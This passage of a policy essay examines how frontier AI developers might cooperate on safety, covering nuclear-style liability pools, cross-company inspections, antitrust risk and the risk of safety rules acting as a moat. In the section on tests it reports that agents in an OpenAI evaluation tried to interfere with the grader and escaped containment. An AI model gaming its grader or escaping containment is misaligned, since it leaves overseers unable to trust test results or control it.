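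Stronger liability could make developers careful even if they profit from each other's accidents. Suppose each rival in the invented industry gains $1bn from an accident, but courts make the owner pay for $30bn of outsiders' losses. The safety measure is then worth $400m a year to the owner and $350m to the club. Each firm has good reason to adopt it if it costs less than $400m a year, whatever its rivals prefer.

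Companies that insure themselves against lawsuits can face regular inspection, because an insurer that may have to pay for an accident wants to know how likely one is. Nuclear plants need insurance to operate, and their insurer sees the scores INPO gives them. AI developers have no comparable requirement, and some insurers may prefer not to cover AI risks. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional wording for general business liability policies that excludes claims arising from generative AI.

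In 2024 the researcher Cristian Trout proposed applying the nuclear industry's system of liability and insurance to frontier AI developers. They would be liable for catastrophic accidents up to a limit, even if they had not been careless, and would have to carry insurance. Trout expected the insurers to study the risks, monitor developers and lobby for stricter regulation.

A pool modelled on the Price-Anderson Act could also make developers watch one another. Suppose each rival gains $1bn in business from an accident but must pay $3bn into a fund for the victims. Each then loses $2bn overall, as in the original example, and the club again values the safety measure at $200m. Outsiders receive $15bn towards their $100bn loss.

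Such a pool would be difficult to set up for AI. The nuclear scheme spreads the cost over 95 reactors, while an AI pool might have six to twelve members, so each would owe far more for a given amount of compensation. The risk would also be harder to price, because nuclear insurers have decades of operating data from similar plants, whereas AI models change every few months and the kind of disaster being insured against has not happened yet. If the law capped developers' liability in return for joining, as it does for reactor owners, outsiders would bear any damage above the cap. A developer that might owe $3bn for a rival's accident would also want to see how that rival worked, which the rival would probably resist.

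### Tests and trade secrets

The agents in OpenAI's test tried to interfere with the grader, a problem that nuclear inspectors do not face with reactors. A club of AI developers would therefore need to confirm that a good score reflected how safe the model was. If members did not trust the scores, they would have little reason to obey a rule that let one company release its model but held back another's.

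The test also caused the accident, since the agents escaped while OpenAI was measuring their hacking skills. A club that required more such tests would have to check that each member could contain the agents it tested. Ferguson's proposal to make developers liable for such tests would encourage better containment, but it might lead some developers to test less.

Embedded evaluators could check a company's containment, including whether anyone had limited the agents' access to the internet. Amodei says such evaluators can see "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its own training and safety practices, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

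Many INPO inspectors come from other utilities, which works because utilities have few secrets from one another, as James Ellis pointed out. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic's training could take a method worth billions of dollars back to her employer. Even if she told no one, Anthropic could not be sure she had forgotten it when she returned to work. Holland & Knight list trade secrets and intellectual property among the legal risks of cooperation on pacing.

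Thomas would have full-time SRO employees examine the developers and people on loan from companies help draft the rules. Using full-time examiners protects secrets better than peer review, but they would have to learn about new methods without recent experience at a leading developer. They would also need rules about when they could go to work for a company they had examined.

Some of the most useful things to inspect, such as the barriers that failed in the 2026 tests, may not be very secret. A visiting engineer could examine those barriers, the alarms and the list of people who can stop a test, and still not learn how the company trains its models. Developers could start by reviewing those precautions at one another's companies and leave the inspection of training methods to independent staff.

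Developers would still have to decide who could read the results. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* reports that the FTC planned to demand information from METR as well as from the developers it had examined. If the regulator can obtain an evaluator's notes, employees may be less open with the evaluator. But the FTC has a strong claim to see evidence that a company misled its customers. INPO and the NRC eased a similar conflict by letting government inspectors read INPO's evaluations but not keep copies.

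### When cooperation becomes collusion

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most other cooperation under the "rule of reason", weighing its benefits to competition against its harms. An agreement to slow down AI could count as an agreement to limit output. The law firm Holland & Knight advises that a court would take a very different view of a promise to fund safety research jointly while each company sets its own timetable.

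Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* similarly distinguishes sharing technical warnings from discussing release dates or investment in training. Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)* (2026) reports that the law firm Vinson & Elkins considers joint safety tests lawful but sees the rule of reason as a weak defence for a pact to slow innovation. The table applies these views to several possible club activities.

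| What the developers agree to do | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Warn one another about jailbreaks and attacks | Low, if they leave out prices and business plans |
| Test models together | Fairly low |
| Require extra safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability | Uncertain, especially if this delays releases |
| Limit the computing used in training, or coordinate release dates | High |
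| Promise not to exceed a minimum safety standard | High, as the carmakers found |

A safety rationale does not automatically justify an agreement between competitors under antitrust law. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering was dangerous, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, takes a more favorable view of agreements between AI developers. He argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run, and that the law permits restrictions necessary to a legitimate joint project.

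The wording of an agreement may matter a good deal. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, thinks the companies hurt their case by announcing that they wanted to slow down, when they could have announced joint safety procedures and treated any delay as a consequence.

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI development. They treat Amodei's essay as a proposal and his rivals' public replies as acceptance. They accept that each company may slow down on its own, but say that slowing down together would give subscribers fewer improvements for their money. The plaintiffs will have to show that the replies created an agreement. This is doubtful, since Elon Musk's entire comment on the essay, "Dario is right", commits nobody to a particular date or limit. In November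 the judge refused to let xAI separate itself from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

### Exemptions and guidance

Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" to cover certain conversations about safety. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for weeks and did not need a waiver, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. The two men may have meant different things, because talking about safety is much less risky than agreeing on a pace. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026).

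Most of the antitrust specialists quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special exemption but wanted the government to explain what it would allow. One warned that industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another preferred guidance because an agency can withdraw it when the technology changes, whereas Congress would have to amend a law.

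Developers have had less antitrust guidance than usual since December 2024, when the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. AI Central noted that the agencies had not replaced them after a public consultation that closed in May 2026. A 2014 statement still says companies can normally share technical information about cyberattacks. The Justice Department is considering new guidance on AI, and a company can ask it to review a particular plan. Such guidance tells developers what the agencies will do, but it does not stop subscribers or state governments from suing them.

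The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some joint ventures and standards bodies more protection from antitrust suits. Courts must judge them under the rule of reason, and the Act limits the damages they may have to pay. A joint testing programme might qualify, but an agreement to stop training would be much harder to present as joint research.

The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection, and Thomas would use it to set up a voluntary AI body before Congress acts. According to Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight*, the president must first initiate the agreement. The attorney general, after consulting the FTC's chairman, must then find that it is necessary for national defence and that no less restrictive arrangement could reasonably serve the same purpose. The government normally publishes the agreement, and meetings are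 public unless there is a reason for secrecy. Companies are protected only while they follow the agreement's terms.

Trump has authorized such agreements twice in his second term, once for munitions makers and once for nuclear-fuel companies. Both were meant to increase supply, so they are not close precedents for slowing an industry down. Joint tests of whether models could help attack a power grid would fit the law better than a limit on training. No court has published a decision on how far the protection extends. A slowdown would also need the support of Trump, who has rejected the idea, and the attorney general would have to consult Ferguson, who is openly suspicious of AI companies' requests.

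### Safety rules as a moat

Ferguson said in September, giving his personal opinion, that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He compared the combination to digging a moat, because new rules could keep competitors out while the exemption let established companies cooperate. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". The French developer Mistral also accused established companies of seeking rules that favoured them, according to The Indian Express' *Sued for seeking 'safer AI'*.

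The White House Accord could have this effect if Congress made it law for all AI developers. AI Central argues that the signatories already have safety teams, outside evaluators and board oversight, while smaller companies and open-weight developers would have to create them.

A speed limit can also protect the leading companies. A developer that is behind has to improve faster than the leader to catch up, so if both must improve at the same slow rate, the gap will remain. This doesn't prove that the leaders are insincere. Amodei has good reason both to fear an accident and to want to keep Anthropic's position, and the same rule could serve both purposes. It would be easier to trust a rule that limited dangerous experiments at the largest companies but let smaller ones catch up to a level already shown to be safe.

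In his second essay, Amodei proposes that Congress set speed limits by law. This would largely avoid the antitrust problem because the companies would be obeying the government rather than making a private deal. They could still lobby for a limit that suited them, so Ferguson's concern about competition would remain.

### Developers outside the club

An agreement among American developers would leave Chinese companies free to continue at full speed. Suppose the members are nine months ahead of an outsider, then halve their speed while the outsider maintains its own. The outsider gains half a month on them every month and catches up in a year and a half. It could catch up sooner by distillation, training its own model on answers from a member's model.

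Amodei wants to protect the American lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips and preventing theft and unauthorized distillation. These measures might give a slowdown more time to work, but they also make China less likely to join it. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described the plan as an attempt to restrain China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

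Competition from outsiders matters less to a club that focuses on preventing accidents. Better barriers around a dangerous test may delay the test by a few days, and warnings about jailbreaks may save members time. American developers could therefore agree on these precautions even if no Chinese company adopted them. They would still be exposed to an accident at a company outside the club, as chemical companies were. But if the accident involved a Chinese model, Congress might restrict foreign models, which would leave American developers with more customers.

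Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall every copy or stop users from removing the safeguards. Inspecting its offices afterward would do little to prevent misuse, so a club would have to examine the model before release.

Members with closed models could let open-weight developers help design the test, and could pay for it when a small developer can't. This could ease some of the suspicion that they want to burden their open rivals. They could also warn those developers about dangerous weaknesses without asking them to join. Membership would then be worth a little less to the companies that pay for it, but a developer warned in time could fix the weakness before publishing a model that nobody can take back.
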